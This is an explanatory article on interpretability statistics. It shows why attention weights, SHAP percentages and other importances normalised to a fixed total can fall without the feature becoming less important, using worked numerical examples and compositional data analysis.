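# Normalised attribution and attention weights: when a falling share does not mean a less important feature

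## Which interpretability tools report shares of a fixed total

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. Many of its tools list the model's inputs or internal parts and give each a number for how much it mattered. Often these numbers add up to a fixed total, 1 or 100%, so each is a share of that total.

A bank might keep such a list for its credit-scoring model. The applicant's income has an importance of 30% in the old version of the model and 15% in the new one. Income may now have half the effect on the score that it used to have, or its effect may be unchanged and another feature's effect may have grown enough to double the total. Here are made-up amounts for both cases, in whatever unit the tool used before calculating percentages.

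| | Income | All other features | Total | Income as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | 7 | 10 | 30% |
| New version, if another feature grew | 3 | 17 | 20 | 15% |
| New version, if income lost half its effect | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 15% |

A reader who has only the percentages cannot tell which of the two happened.

The numbers under "Income" and "All other features" are raw amounts. An operation called closure converts a list of positive amounts into shares by dividing each amount by the sum of them all. Closure turns both (3, 7) and (30, 70) into (0.3, 0.7), so the original total cannot be recovered from the shares. Statisticians call the resulting list a composition. *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) describes compositional data analysis as a framework for data in which only the relative sizes of the parts carry information.

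Whether a list of importances really consists of shares of a fixed total depends on where the total comes from. The model may compute it, it may be inherent in the model's output, or an analyst may impose it to make the results easier to display.

### Attention rows

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and moves information between them through a step called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation. For the token at a given position, the network computes a list of numbers called a query. For every token visible from that position, it computes two more lists, a key and a value. The attention score for a query and a key is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the square root of the number of entries in each.

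The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights from one query position to all the tokens it can attend to form an attention row. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the products.

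So the softmax contains a closure, which the transformer itself, not an analyst, performs in every row. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) therefore treat attention rows as compositions in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) writes the same fact as a subtraction, in which the logarithm of a weight is the token's score minus the logarithm of the row's sum. For the first token in the example, this gives 2 − 2.41 = −0.41. The 2.41 is the same for every token in the row and depends on all three scores, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores.

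In trained language models, a single token, usually the first, often takes a large share of the attention in a row regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such a token an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, and the other tokens in the row are its content tokens. When Llama-2-13B could no longer attend to the earliest tokens of a book, its perplexity on the text (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 5,158. Restoring the first four tokens lowered the perplexity to 5.40, and putting four line breaks in their place lowered it to 5.60, so position matters much more than meaning.

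Their explanation is that the weights must add up to one even when a query matches none of the tokens well, so the surplus lands on a token that nearly every later position can see. This surplus can be most of the row's total weight. Papamichalis and Ruane cite roughly 80% for the first token in a typical prompt to Llama-3.1-405B.

The constant sum is a design choice, and researchers have trained models without it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tried sigmoid attention, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1 without dividing by a sum. No sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) compares one-layer models on a single artificial task. The softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first position everywhere except at the task's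 trigger token. A model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves out the softmax, reached comparable accuracy with almost no weight on the first position.

A milder variant, proposed by Miller in 2023 and described in *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), adds a constant to the softmax's denominator. If there are three tokens, each with a score of −5, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of one third, while the variant with a constant of 1 gives each less than 0.01. Xiao and colleagues note that the variant is equivalent to an ordinary softmax with one extra token whose key and value are all zeros. The row therefore still sums to one if the extra token is included.

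Both Xiao and colleagues and Gu and colleagues use "attention scores" to mean the weights that come out of the softmax, whereas the attention score defined above is a number that goes into it.

### Class probabilities

A classifier also usually ends with a softmax, which turns one number per class, called a logit, into a probability. In a language model, the classes are all the tokens that could come next, and Vaswani and colleagues use a softmax to compute their probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. For example, logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as logits of 2, 1 and 0. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) builds on this well-known property.

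Class probabilities must have a constant sum because exactly one class is supposed to be right and the probabilities have to cover all the cases, so no redesign would remove this constraint. It affects an explanation when the tool measures a feature's effect as a change in the probability of one class. Papers differ in which output they use. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines its problem for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, uses the logit of the class in question, which has no upper limit and no fixed sum with the logits of other classes.

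### Raw attributions and loss changes

An attribution is a number that a method assigns to an input feature, or to a component of the model, for its part in an output. It needs a baseline for comparison, which is an input that stands for the absence of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image for image models and a vector of zeros for text. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages how steeply the output changes with each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

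Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers. With (0, 0) as the baseline, each number gets 1/2 at the input (1, 1), for a sum of 1. At (2, 3), each gets 3, for a sum of 6. Completeness holds at both inputs, but the total changes. The attributions also depend on the baseline. At (1, 1) with (1, 0) as the baseline, the first number gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

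Shapley values, which come from game theory, obey a similar rule. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee built the widely used SHAP method on these values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Their "local accuracy" property is essentially completeness, since it requires a base value plus all the contributions to equal the model's output. CatBoost, a library for models made of many decision trees, uses the average prediction as the base value, as its *ShapValues* documentation explains. If the average prediction is 0.5, the SHAP values sum to 0.4 when the prediction is 0.9 and to 0.1 when it is 0.6.

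Completeness ties the sum of the attributions to the model's output for a particular input, so the total varies between inputs. Raw Shapley values and raw Integrated Gradients therefore preserve the size of the total, which is lost when attributions are rescaled to a fixed sum (closure).

Other tools take a part out of the model and measure how much worse the predictions get. CatBoost's *Feature importance* lists one such measure, LossFunctionChange. For a loss (an error measure that training tries to minimise), it is the loss without the feature minus the loss with it. Retraining the model once per feature would take a lot of computation, so CatBoost approximates the model without the feature by removing that feature from all the existing trees. The result is negative when the model does better without the feature. The values for different features need not add up to a fixed total.

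### Percentages made for display

For models that do not rank items, CatBoost's default importance is a different measure, PredictionValuesChange, which the library rescales so that the importances of all features always sum to 100. CatBoost thus offers both a list with a fixed total and a list without one, and calls both feature importance.

Analysts often do the same to SHAP values. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) gives a formula for a single data point, which divides the absolute value of one feature's contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions. For a whole data set, analysts usually start with the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of a feature's contributions across cases with their signs dropped. Dropping the signs changes the total. Contributions of +3 and −2 sum to 1, which is the sum that completeness ties to the output,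 but their absolute values sum to 5, so the percentages are 60 and 40.

There is usually a sensible reason to normalise. *SMACE* (2021), a method for explaining decisions that combine several models, gives the example of a company with one model for the risk that a customer leaves and another for the customer's lifetime value. A feature's contribution to the second may be far larger only because the two outputs have different units. *SMACE* divides each model's contributions by their sum to put them on one scale. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of particles that carry drugs to organs other than the liver, normalises mean absolute SHAP values within each of three models to compare features across them.

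A percentage is not always a share of a fixed total, and the quickest check is to add up the column. In Minitab's *Relative variable importance*, the most important predictor is always set to 100% and the rest are scaled in proportion to it. The second predictor in its heart-disease example has 89.7%, so the first two alone add up to 189.7%. The machine-learning platform H2O's page on *Permutation Variable Importance* lists separate columns for relative importance, scaled importance and percentage. According to *Variable Importance*, H2O's plots show values scaled between 0 and 1, but the raw values are also available.

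### Comparisons that depend on the total

Closure preserves the order of the parts within a single list of shares, because it divides every part by the same positive number. Softmax also preserves order, since a higher score always gives a higher weight in the same row.

The trouble starts when someone sets a share from one list beside a share from another, because the two lists may have had different totals. This covers a good deal of everyday practice:

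- the weight on a token in two prompts, or a feature's percentage for two customers;
- the same attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) at two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments of training;
- one feature's SHAP percentage in two models;
- the same percentage in two cohorts, for instance patients from two hospitals.

The nanoparticle study ranks the features inside each model and takes the median of the three ranks, which normalisation does not affect. Where two features tie, the study averages their normalised importances across the three models, and that average does depend on the three totals. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026), which deals with models that predict the diameter of spun fibres, computes raw mean absolute SHAP values instead of shares and compares only the rankings. Ranks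 are still relative, so a feature can drop from second place to third between two models because another feature overtook it.

Raw amounts are not shares of a fixed total, but some comparisons between them are still invalid. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to financial language, allows comparing one feature, such as the word "earnings", between two models that share the same inputs. It rules out comparing the importance of gross margin to Amazon with the importance of earnings to Tesla, where both the feature and the model differ.

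## Why one growing part lowers every other share

Suppose three parts, A, B and C, have raw amounts of 10, 6 and 4, which could be the sizes of three features' contributions to a prediction. The total is 20, so the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If A triples to 30 while B and C stay the same, the total doubles to 40 and the shares become 75%, 15% and 10%. The shares of B and C have halved even though their raw amounts have not changed.

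The general rule takes only a little algebra. Call the raw amount of part i aᵢ, the total T and the share sᵢ = aᵢ/T. Each part grows by its own factor gᵢ, which is 3 for a part that triples, 1 for a part that stays the same and less than 1 for a part that shrinks. The new raw amount is gᵢaᵢ, and the new total is the sum of gₖaₖ over all parts k. Dividing both by the old total T gives:

new share of part i = sᵢgᵢ / Σₖ sₖgₖ

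The sum in the denominator is the average of the growth factors, weighted by each part's old share. It is also the factor by which the total grew, in the example 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 2. A part's share rises only if its growth factor exceeds this average.

A part can grow and still lose share. Suppose B grows from 6 to 7.2 while A triples and C stays the same. The total rises from 20 to 41.2, a factor of 2.06, but B grows by a factor of only 1.2, so its share falls from 30% to 17.5%. To keep its 30%, B would have had to grow to about 14.6.

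If only one part grows, every other share is multiplied by 1/(1 + s(g − 1)), where s is the old share of the growing part and g is its growth factor. For the same growth factor, the other shares shrink more if the growing part started with a larger share. When A triples from a share of 50%, the other shares halve. If C tripled instead, from a share of 20%, A and B would keep 71% of their shares. If a part with a share of 1% tripled, the others would keep about 98% of theirs.

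When several parts grow at once, some of them can gain share together. If A and B both triple, their shares rise to 58% and 35%, and C drops to 8%. A rise in one share must lower at least one other, as Lovell, Chua and McGrath (2020) point out in *Counts* for data from molecular biology, but it need not lower them all.

### The rule in an attention row

In an attention row, the raw amounts are the exponentials of the attention scores. Scores of about 2.30, 1.79 and 1.39 have exponentials of 10, 6 and 4, so the softmax gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Adding a number d to one score multiplies that token's exponential by e^d. Adding 1.10, the logarithm of 3, to the first token's score therefore triples its exponential, and the weights become 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, even though the other two tokens' scores have not changed.

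For a small d, e to the power d is about 1 + d, so the common factor becomes roughly 1 − sₖd, where sₖ is the weight of the token whose score went up. This gives the softmax derivatives. As the score of token k rises, the weight of any other token j changes at a rate of −sⱼsₖ, and token k's weight changes at a rate of sₖ(1 − sₖ). In the example, the rates for the first token's score are +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10, which add up to zero. Raising that score by 0.1 moves the weights to about 0.525, 0.285 and 0.190.

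Every other token's weight falls at the same proportional rate, sₖ, so tokens with more weight lose more percentage points. A list of tokens ranked by percentage points lost will therefore tend to start with those that had the most attention weight, even if one rising score elsewhere in the row caused all the falls.

### Which part moved?

As with the bank's credit-scoring model, you cannot tell from the percentages alone which part changed. The three different changes below all start from (10, 6, 4) and end at the same shares.

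| What happened | New raw amounts | New total | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tripled, B and C stayed the same | 30, 6, 4 | 40 | 75%, 15%, 10% |
| A grew by half, B and C halved | 15, 3, 2 | 20 | 75%, 15%, 10% |
| A stayed the same, B and C fell to a third | 10, 2, 1.33 | 13.33 | 75%, 15%, 10% |

Dividing each new share by the old one gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. By the rule above, these are the growth factors divided by their average. Multiplying every growth factor by the same number multiplies the average by it too, so these results do not change. The shares therefore determine the ratios between the growth factors but not their sizes. Here, A's growth factor was three times that of B or C, as it is in every row of the table.

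We could tell which row is correct if we knew that the total had stayed at 20, which fits only the second row, or that B had stayed at 6, which fits only the first. If B stayed at 6, it also serves as a reference for the other parts.

Lovell and colleagues took all 1,000 combinations of three whole numbers from 1 to 10 and divided each combination by its sum, which left only 841 different compositions.

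Biologists who have only shares often rely on an assumption, for instance that most parts did not change. Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *DeepCoDA*, call such assumptions untestable. In the example, biologists who assumed that most parts did not change would choose the first row of the table, where two of the three parts stayed the same, but the shares fit the other two rows equally well.

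### Correlations that come from the constant sum

The comparison so far has used only two lists, one before and one after. An analyst with many lists, such as one for every prompt or customer, may want to know which shares rise and fall together. The usual measure is covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

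The statistician John Aitchison gives a short proof that shares cannot all be uncorrelated. Write a, b and c for the shares of A, B and C. Their sum is always 1, and the covariance of anything with a constant is zero, so cov(a, a + b + c) = 0. The covariance of a with itself is its variance. Splitting up the sum therefore gives:

cov(a, b) + cov(a, c) = −var(a)

If a varies at all, its variance is positive, so at least one of the covariances on the left must be negative. The same proof works for a list of any length. Aitchison (1984), in *The Statistical Analysis of Geochemical Compositions*, calls this the negative bias difficulty.

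The two lists from the start of this section provide a check. A's share is 50% in one list and 75% in the other, so its variance is 156.25 squared percentage points. Its covariance is −93.75 with B's share and −62.5 with C's, which add up to −156.25. The shares of B and C have a covariance of +37.5 because both halved, even though their raw amounts were 6 and 4 in both lists.

The forced negative correlations may be very weak when there are many parts. If all n parts vary alike and are equally related to one another, each pair of shares has a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three parts and about −0.01 for a hundred. But a single large part that varies a lot will push all the other shares up and down together, however many there are. This can give the other shares strong positive correlations with one another, as happened to B and C.

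Long before machine learning, Karl Pearson warned in 1897 that using ratios in the measurement of organs may produce a "spurious correlation". Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains this with bones. If you measure three bones of the human skeleton, group the measurements in threes at random, and divide two measurements in each group by the third, the two ratios will probably have a correlation close to 0.5, even though the bones in each group are unrelated.

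The 0.5 can be derived by taking logarithms. The logarithm of each ratio is the logarithm of one bone's length minus the logarithm of the common divisor. If the logarithms of the three measurements are independent and each has variance v, then each log-ratio has variance 2v. The two log-ratios have a covariance of v, all of it due to the divisor, so their correlation is v/(2v) = 0.5. Pearson's correlation is positive because a long third bone makes both ratios small. With shares, the divisor is the total, which includes the numerators, so some of the correlations have to be negative.

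Geologists met the problem in the chemical analysis of rocks, which reports percentages. By Aitchison's account, Felix Chayes and a few others brought it to their attention around 1960. In 1966, Chayes and the statistician William Kruskal proposed a test of whether a set of percentages could have come from raw amounts that were independent of one another. Kork's *Examination of the Chayes-Kruskal procedure for testing correlations between proportions* (1977) concluded that it is essentially impossible even to identify which raw amounts are correlated, and that many variables and a large sample do not help. Aitchison objected to the test because many sets of raw amounts correspond to a single composition, as in the table above.

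Aitchison had presented his alternative to the Royal Statistical Society in January 1982. He proposed analysing the logarithms of the ratios between parts, because closure does not change those ratios. Two years later he wrote that geologists already knew this but had not realised that they should base their whole analysis on ratios. One stated aim of his 1984 article was to persuade journal editors to reject every paper that applied standard methods to percentages.

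### Leaving a part out

Few lists of shares are complete. A laboratory may detect only some of the substances in a sample. An analyst may also drop a part and rescale the rest to sum to one, for instance by removing the attention sink from an attention row. Statisticians call the result a subcomposition.

Rescaling does not affect the ratio between two remaining parts, because it divides both by the same subtotal (Greenacre, 2017). If A is left out of the example, B and C have shares of 60% and 40% both before and after the change, so B is still 1.5 times C, as in the full list. Leaving A out removes the apparent fall of B and C, but it would do so in every row of the table, including the two where B and C really shrank. A constant 60/40 split means only that B and C changed by the same factor.

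A result has subcompositional coherence if it stays the same whether an analyst uses the full list of parts or only some of them. Ratios between parts have this property, but correlations between shares do not. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a soil survey of Northern Ireland, with 52 chemical elements measured in 6,799 samples. In the full data, the shares of lanthanum and yttrium have a correlation of 0.479. If a geochemist used only the nine rare earth elements, which include these two, and rescaled their shares to sum to one, the correlation would be −0.344. The ratio of lanthanum to yttrium in each sample is the same in both calculations.

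The correlation changes because the omitted parts take up a different share of each sample. *Compositional data analysis* (Greenacre, 2021) illustrates this with European government budgets. If a table lists only four kinds of spending, adding a fifth lowers all four percentages, but by more in some countries than in others. If the omitted parts had the same combined share in every sample, omitting them would multiply all the remaining shares by the same constant, and the correlations would not change.

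Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues think that most analyses don't need exact coherence, because in data with hundreds or thousands of parts the incoherence can become too small to matter. That is reasonable if no part stands out, but less reassuring for an attention row, where one token may have most of the weight and that weight may vary from row to row.

### Models whose inputs are shares

Quinn and colleagues study health data such as the mix of bacteria in a patient's gut. Sequencing machines measure this mix only as proportions, so nobody knows the raw amounts. To find out how this affects an explanation, they simulated data for which they knew both the proportions and the raw amounts.

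The first data set had four kinds of bacteria in 1,000 simulated patients, some sick and some healthy. Kinds 2, 3 and 4 multiplied in the sick patients, and kind 1 stayed the same in everyone. The second data set imitated a genetic mutation that makes a cell produce far more of 90% of its gene transcripts and the same amount of the rest. One of its ten features never changed.

On each data set they trained a lasso, a type of regression that penalises the size of its coefficients and sets many of them to zero, once on the raw amounts and once on the shares. On the raw amounts, the lasso correctly gave the feature that never changed a weight of zero. On the shares, it gave that feature a large weight and gave zero weight to the features that really differed between the groups.

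For example, suppose a healthy patient has 10 units of each of four kinds of bacteria, while a sick patient has 10 units of kind 1 and 30 units of each of the others. Kind 1 then has a share of 25% in healthy patients and 10% in sick ones, so its share alone separates the two groups perfectly. Because the share of kind 1 equals 1 minus the other three shares, a model with one coefficient on kind 1 can make the same predictions as a model with three equal coefficients on the others. The lasso penalises one coefficient less than three of the same size.

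The large weight describes the regression correctly, since its predictions do depend on the share of kind 1. But a biologist would be wrong to conclude from it that kind 1 has something to do with the disease. Both data sets are small, and Quinn and colleagues designed them so that the totals differ between the groups. The simulation therefore shows that a complete reversal can happen, but not how often it happens in real data.

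The DeepCoDA neural network uses the shares only through log-contrasts, which are weighted sums of logarithms whose weights add up to zero. Closure subtracts the logarithm of the total from the logarithm of every part. These subtractions cancel out because the weights add up to zero, so raw amounts and shares give the same result. On 25 real data sets, the network predicted about as well as simpler methods, but its explanations were not always simple. For one data set, some of the log-contrasts it learned involved 144 of the 153 parts.

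Many importance measures change one input to a trained model and hold the others fixed, which is impossible if the inputs must sum to one. Raising A's share from 50% to 75% while B and C stay at 30% and 20% gives a total of 125%. Huang, Ailer and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data*, object to two standard tools, partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction as one input varies) and averages of partial derivatives, because both evaluate the model on inputs that could never occur.

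A measure called compositional feature influence replaces the derivatives. It multiplies one part by a factor, rescales the list to sum to one and records how fast the prediction changes as the factor moves away from 1, averaged over the data. When the factor is above 1, the rescaling shrinks all the other shares in proportion. The paper's example is the function 2 log x₁ − log x₂ − log x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three of the four shares in a list. The measure gives 2, −1 and −1 for these shares and 0 for the fourth. The fourth gets 0 because increasing it lowers x₁, x₂ and x₃ without changing their ratios, and the function depends only on those ratios.

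When A's share grows, the others can shrink in different ways. If A gains 10 percentage points from a starting point of 50/30/20 and B and C shrink in proportion, the shares become 60/24/16. If only C shrinks, they become 60/30/10, and the model's prediction may well be different. The effect of A's share is therefore undefined until we know how the other shares change. Lundborg and Pfister (2026), in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, ask the analyst to specify the change to the whole list in advance. One of their examples sets a part to zero and rescales the others, which would turn 50/30/20 into 0/60/40. Another moves all the shares closer to equality to estimate the effect of diversity, such as the racial diversity of a school. They warn that flexible machine-learning measures can be just as misleading as older statistical ones if they ignore the constant sum.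 Interpreting the estimated effect as causal requires further assumptions about how the data were generated.

In the work of Quinn, Huang, Lundborg and their co-authors, the model's inputs are shares, and the explanation can contain any numbers, including negative ones. With attention rows and SHAP percentages, the explanation consists of shares, while the inputs may be ordinary text or measurements. The share-change rule and the negative covariances hold in both cases because they hold for any list of positive amounts divided by its total.

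The DeepCoDA result does not transfer so directly, because the misleading weight came from a regression trained on shares. To reproduce it with explanations, an analyst would have to use the explanations as data, for example by training a classifier to tell two kinds of prompt apart from their attention weights. Another difference is that the raw amounts of bacteria in a real sample are unknown, whereas software that prints a SHAP percentage has already computed the raw contribution, and a transformer computes its attention scores before it applies the softmax. A researcher who trains a model on the proportions of gut bacteria and then reports SHAP percentages can therefore recover the total SHAP contribution but not the total amount of bacteria.

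## When a lower attention weight is a real change in the model

A token's attention weight can halve because another token's score went up. This fall is a real change in the model, not just an artefact of the division, because the model's next step uses the weights that the softmax produces. By contrast, an analyst converts SHAP values to percentages after the model has made its prediction, so the percentages cannot affect it.

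For one query position, the output of an attention head is a weighted sum:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here wᵢ is the attention weight of token i and vᵢ is its value vector. The layer also multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Multiplying each value vector by that matrix before summing gives the same result, so from here on "value vector" means the vector after this multiplication.

The attention scores do not appear in the sum. If a token's weight falls from 0.30 to 0.15, the token adds half as much to the output, whether its own score fell or another token's score rose. The fall is therefore real. But "has this token become less important?" can mean three different things:

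- Did the token's attention score change? The score depends only on the query and the token's own key.
- Did its weight change? The weight depends on every score in the row.
- Did its effect on the output change? The effect depends on the weight, the value vector and what later layers do with the result.

### The same weights with two different value vectors

In the previous section's attention row, only A's score rises, by 1.10, and the weights on A, B and C go from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Suppose A is an attention sink, and B and C are content tokens with value vectors (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0). Real value vectors have many more entries.

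| A's value vector | Head output before | Head output after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (1.5, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 10) | (3, 2, 5) | (1.5, 1, 7.5) |

If A's value vector is zero, the output keeps its direction, but its length, or norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), halves from about 3.6 to 1.8. If A's value vector is large, the output turns about 22 degrees towards that vector and gets longer, from 6.2 to 7.7. In both rows, B's score stays the same, its weight halves, and the amount it adds to the output's first entry falls from 3 to 1.5.

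In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) write the content tokens' part of the output, in the general case, as (1 − the sink's weight) times the weighted average of their value vectors, with the weights rescaled to sum to one. In the example, the average stays at (6, 4, 0) while the first factor drops from 0.5 to 0.25. As long as the content tokens' scores do not change relative to one another, the sink's weight changes only the size of their part of the output.

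### The residual stream and normalisation

A transformer adds the outputs of all the heads in a layer to the residual stream, a vector at each position that accumulates the results of earlier layers. Most current language models then normalise this vector before passing it to the next step. A common method, RMS normalisation, divides each entry by the square root of the mean squared entry, then multiplies it by a learned scale factor. Layer normalisation, an older method, subtracts the mean from each entry before doing the same.

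Normalisation does not completely undo the halving, because the residual stream contains more than the head's output. If it contained only that output, (3, 2, 0) and (1.5, 1, 0) would normalise to the same vector, since they differ only in length. Suppose the stream already holds (1, 2, 4). The table below shows the result of adding each of the four outputs to it and applying RMS normalisation without the learned scale factors.

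| A's value vector | Stream before | Stream after | Normalised before | Normalised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 4) | (2.5, 3, 4) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.77, 0.93, 1.24) |
| (0, 0, 10) | (4, 4, 9) | (2.5, 3, 11.5) | (0.65, 0.65, 1.47) | (0.36, 0.43, 1.64) |

So the growth of an empty sink does affect the next layer, because it makes this head's contribution smaller relative to everything else in the stream. The effect is weaker when the rest of the stream is larger. With (10, 20, 40) in the stream instead of (1, 2, 4), the first normalised entry would fall only from 0.47 to 0.43.

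In the first row, the third entry rises from 1 to 1.24, although no token in this head added anything to it. RMS normalisation fixes the sum of the squared entries, much as closure fixes the sum of the shares, so when some entries shrink, the others grow. Comparing normalised activations can therefore lead a researcher to the same mistake as comparing attention weights.

### Why there is no absolute score to recover

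The scores a transformer computes before the softmax show more than the weights do, but they don't by themselves show which token really changed, because their overall level is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every score in a row multiplies every exponential and their sum by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. The same is true of a classifier's logits.

In the previous section, the final shares were the same whether A tripled or B and C fell to a third of their original values. At most one of these can be true of bacteria in a gut, but in attention the two cases give scores that differ only by a constant of 1.10 across the row, so the head's output is identical.

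We can also easily change the level of the scores while leaving the model's output text exactly the same. If we add the same vector to every key in a row, every score changes by the same amount, which is the dot product of the query with that vector, divided by the square root of the key dimension.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, ran into this problem in Pixtral-12B, a model that takes images as well as text. One image token received 49% of the attention that the question's tokens gave to the image, because its key pointed the same way as the key of the text's attention sink. Setting the key's component in that direction to zero only reduced the token's share to 25%, because Pixtral's image keys generally have a negative component in that direction, so zero was still far above the others. When the researchers set the component to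 the median of the image keys instead, the token's share fell to zero. Setting the component to zero for randomly chosen ordinary image tokens raised their combined share from zero to 56%.

A researcher can establish which scores moved relative to which others, and whether a key or the query caused the change. A change in one token's key affects only that token's score in a given row, but a change in the query can move every score at once, and then it may be impossible to single out one token as the one that changed.

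### An exact rule from scores to weights

The softmax derivatives give the change in each weight for a very small change in a score, and are less accurate for a change of 1.10. With starting weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, they give a gain of 0.275 for A and a loss of 0.165 for B, while the true changes are 0.25 and 0.15.

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a rule that is exact for changes of any size. They need it for an attribution method that compares two runs of a language model, one on the original prompt and one in which an end-of-text token replaces each word to be explained. The method divides the difference in the log-probability of a fixed response among those words.

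The rule uses the logarithmic mean of a token's old and new weights, which is the difference between the two weights divided by the difference between their logarithms. This mean always lies between the two weights. For A it is 0.25/0.405 = 0.617, and for B and C it is 0.216 and 0.144. The rule then has two steps:

1. Average the score changes of all the tokens, using the logarithmic means as weights. Only A's score changed, so the average is 0.617 × 1.099 / 0.977 = 0.693.
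2. Subtract this average from each token's own score change and multiply the result by the token's logarithmic mean. For A, this gives 0.617 × (1.099 − 0.693) = 0.25. For B, it gives 0.216 × (0 − 0.693) = −0.15.

The average of 0.693 is the logarithm of 2, the factor by which the sum of the exponentials grew. If every score rises by the same constant, each token's change equals the average, and the rule correctly gives zero change for every weight.

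*DeltaTrace* also applies the rule in reverse, from a change in the output to the scores that caused it. In the example, B adds 1.5 less to the first entry of the output. Only A's score changed, so the rule assigns the whole loss to A's score. If the scores of B and C had each fallen by 1.10 instead, the weights and the output would have changed in the same way. But the rule would have assigned −1.85 to B's score and +0.35 to C's, again totalling −1.5, because the drop in C's score left more weight for B. A tool that has only the weights cannot divide the loss this way, because the weights do not determine which scores changed.

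*DeltaTrace* had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, in a test that masks the highest-ranked words and measures how fast the response becomes less probable. This supports the method as a whole, but the softmax rule doesn't depend on such evidence because it is a mathematical identity.

### Measuring what a token adds

Researchers had evidence well before the 2026 work on sinks that a large weight can accompany a small contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. BERT is a language model from 2018 that puts a separator token after each passage of its input. Earlier work had found that this token often receives very large attention weights, but that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions of masked words.

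Kobayashi's team measured the length of each token's weighted value vector, wᵢvᵢ, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator contributed little, because its value vector was usually short when its weight was large. The rank correlation between attention weight and value vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its value vector but 0.06 with its attention weight, so this pattern would not be visible from the weights alone.

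These lengths have no fixed total. In the worked example, B's length would fall from 3 to 1.5 whatever A's value vector is, and A's length would stay at zero if A's value vector were zero. A length leaves out direction, so two tokens that push the output in opposite directions both get positive numbers, although they partly cancel each other.

Contribution weights take direction into account. Cunningham and Muça Cirone take the dot product of a token's weighted value vector with the head's output and divide it by the squared length of that output. The result is positive if the token pushes in the direction of the output and negative if it pushes against it. The contribution weights in a row also sum to one, so growth in one of them can again lower the others:

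| A's value vector | Contribution weights before (A, B, C) | Contribution weights after (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0.69, 0.31 | 0, 0.69, 0.31 |
| (0, 0, 10) | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.02 |

In the first row, the contribution weights do not show that the head's output has halved. In the second, B's contribution weight drops to about a sixth of its old value, although the vector B adds has only halved. Contribution weights are a better guide than attention weights to what made up a single output, but comparing them between two prompts has the same problem as comparing any other shares. A second version of the measure uses the combined output of all the heads in a layer. It would show the halving in the first row unless the other heads' outputs shrank by the same factor, but its weights must also sum to one.

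In Llama models, the first token's share of attention is much larger than its share of the contributions. It receives 63% of the attention in the 1-billion-parameter model and accounts for 24% of the contributions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone give 71% and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but their table has identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In the 8-billion-parameter model, attention weights explain only 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution weights, compared with 45% for the other tokens. A change in a later token's attention weight is therefore much more informative about its contribution than a change in the first token's, though more than half of the variation remains unexplained.

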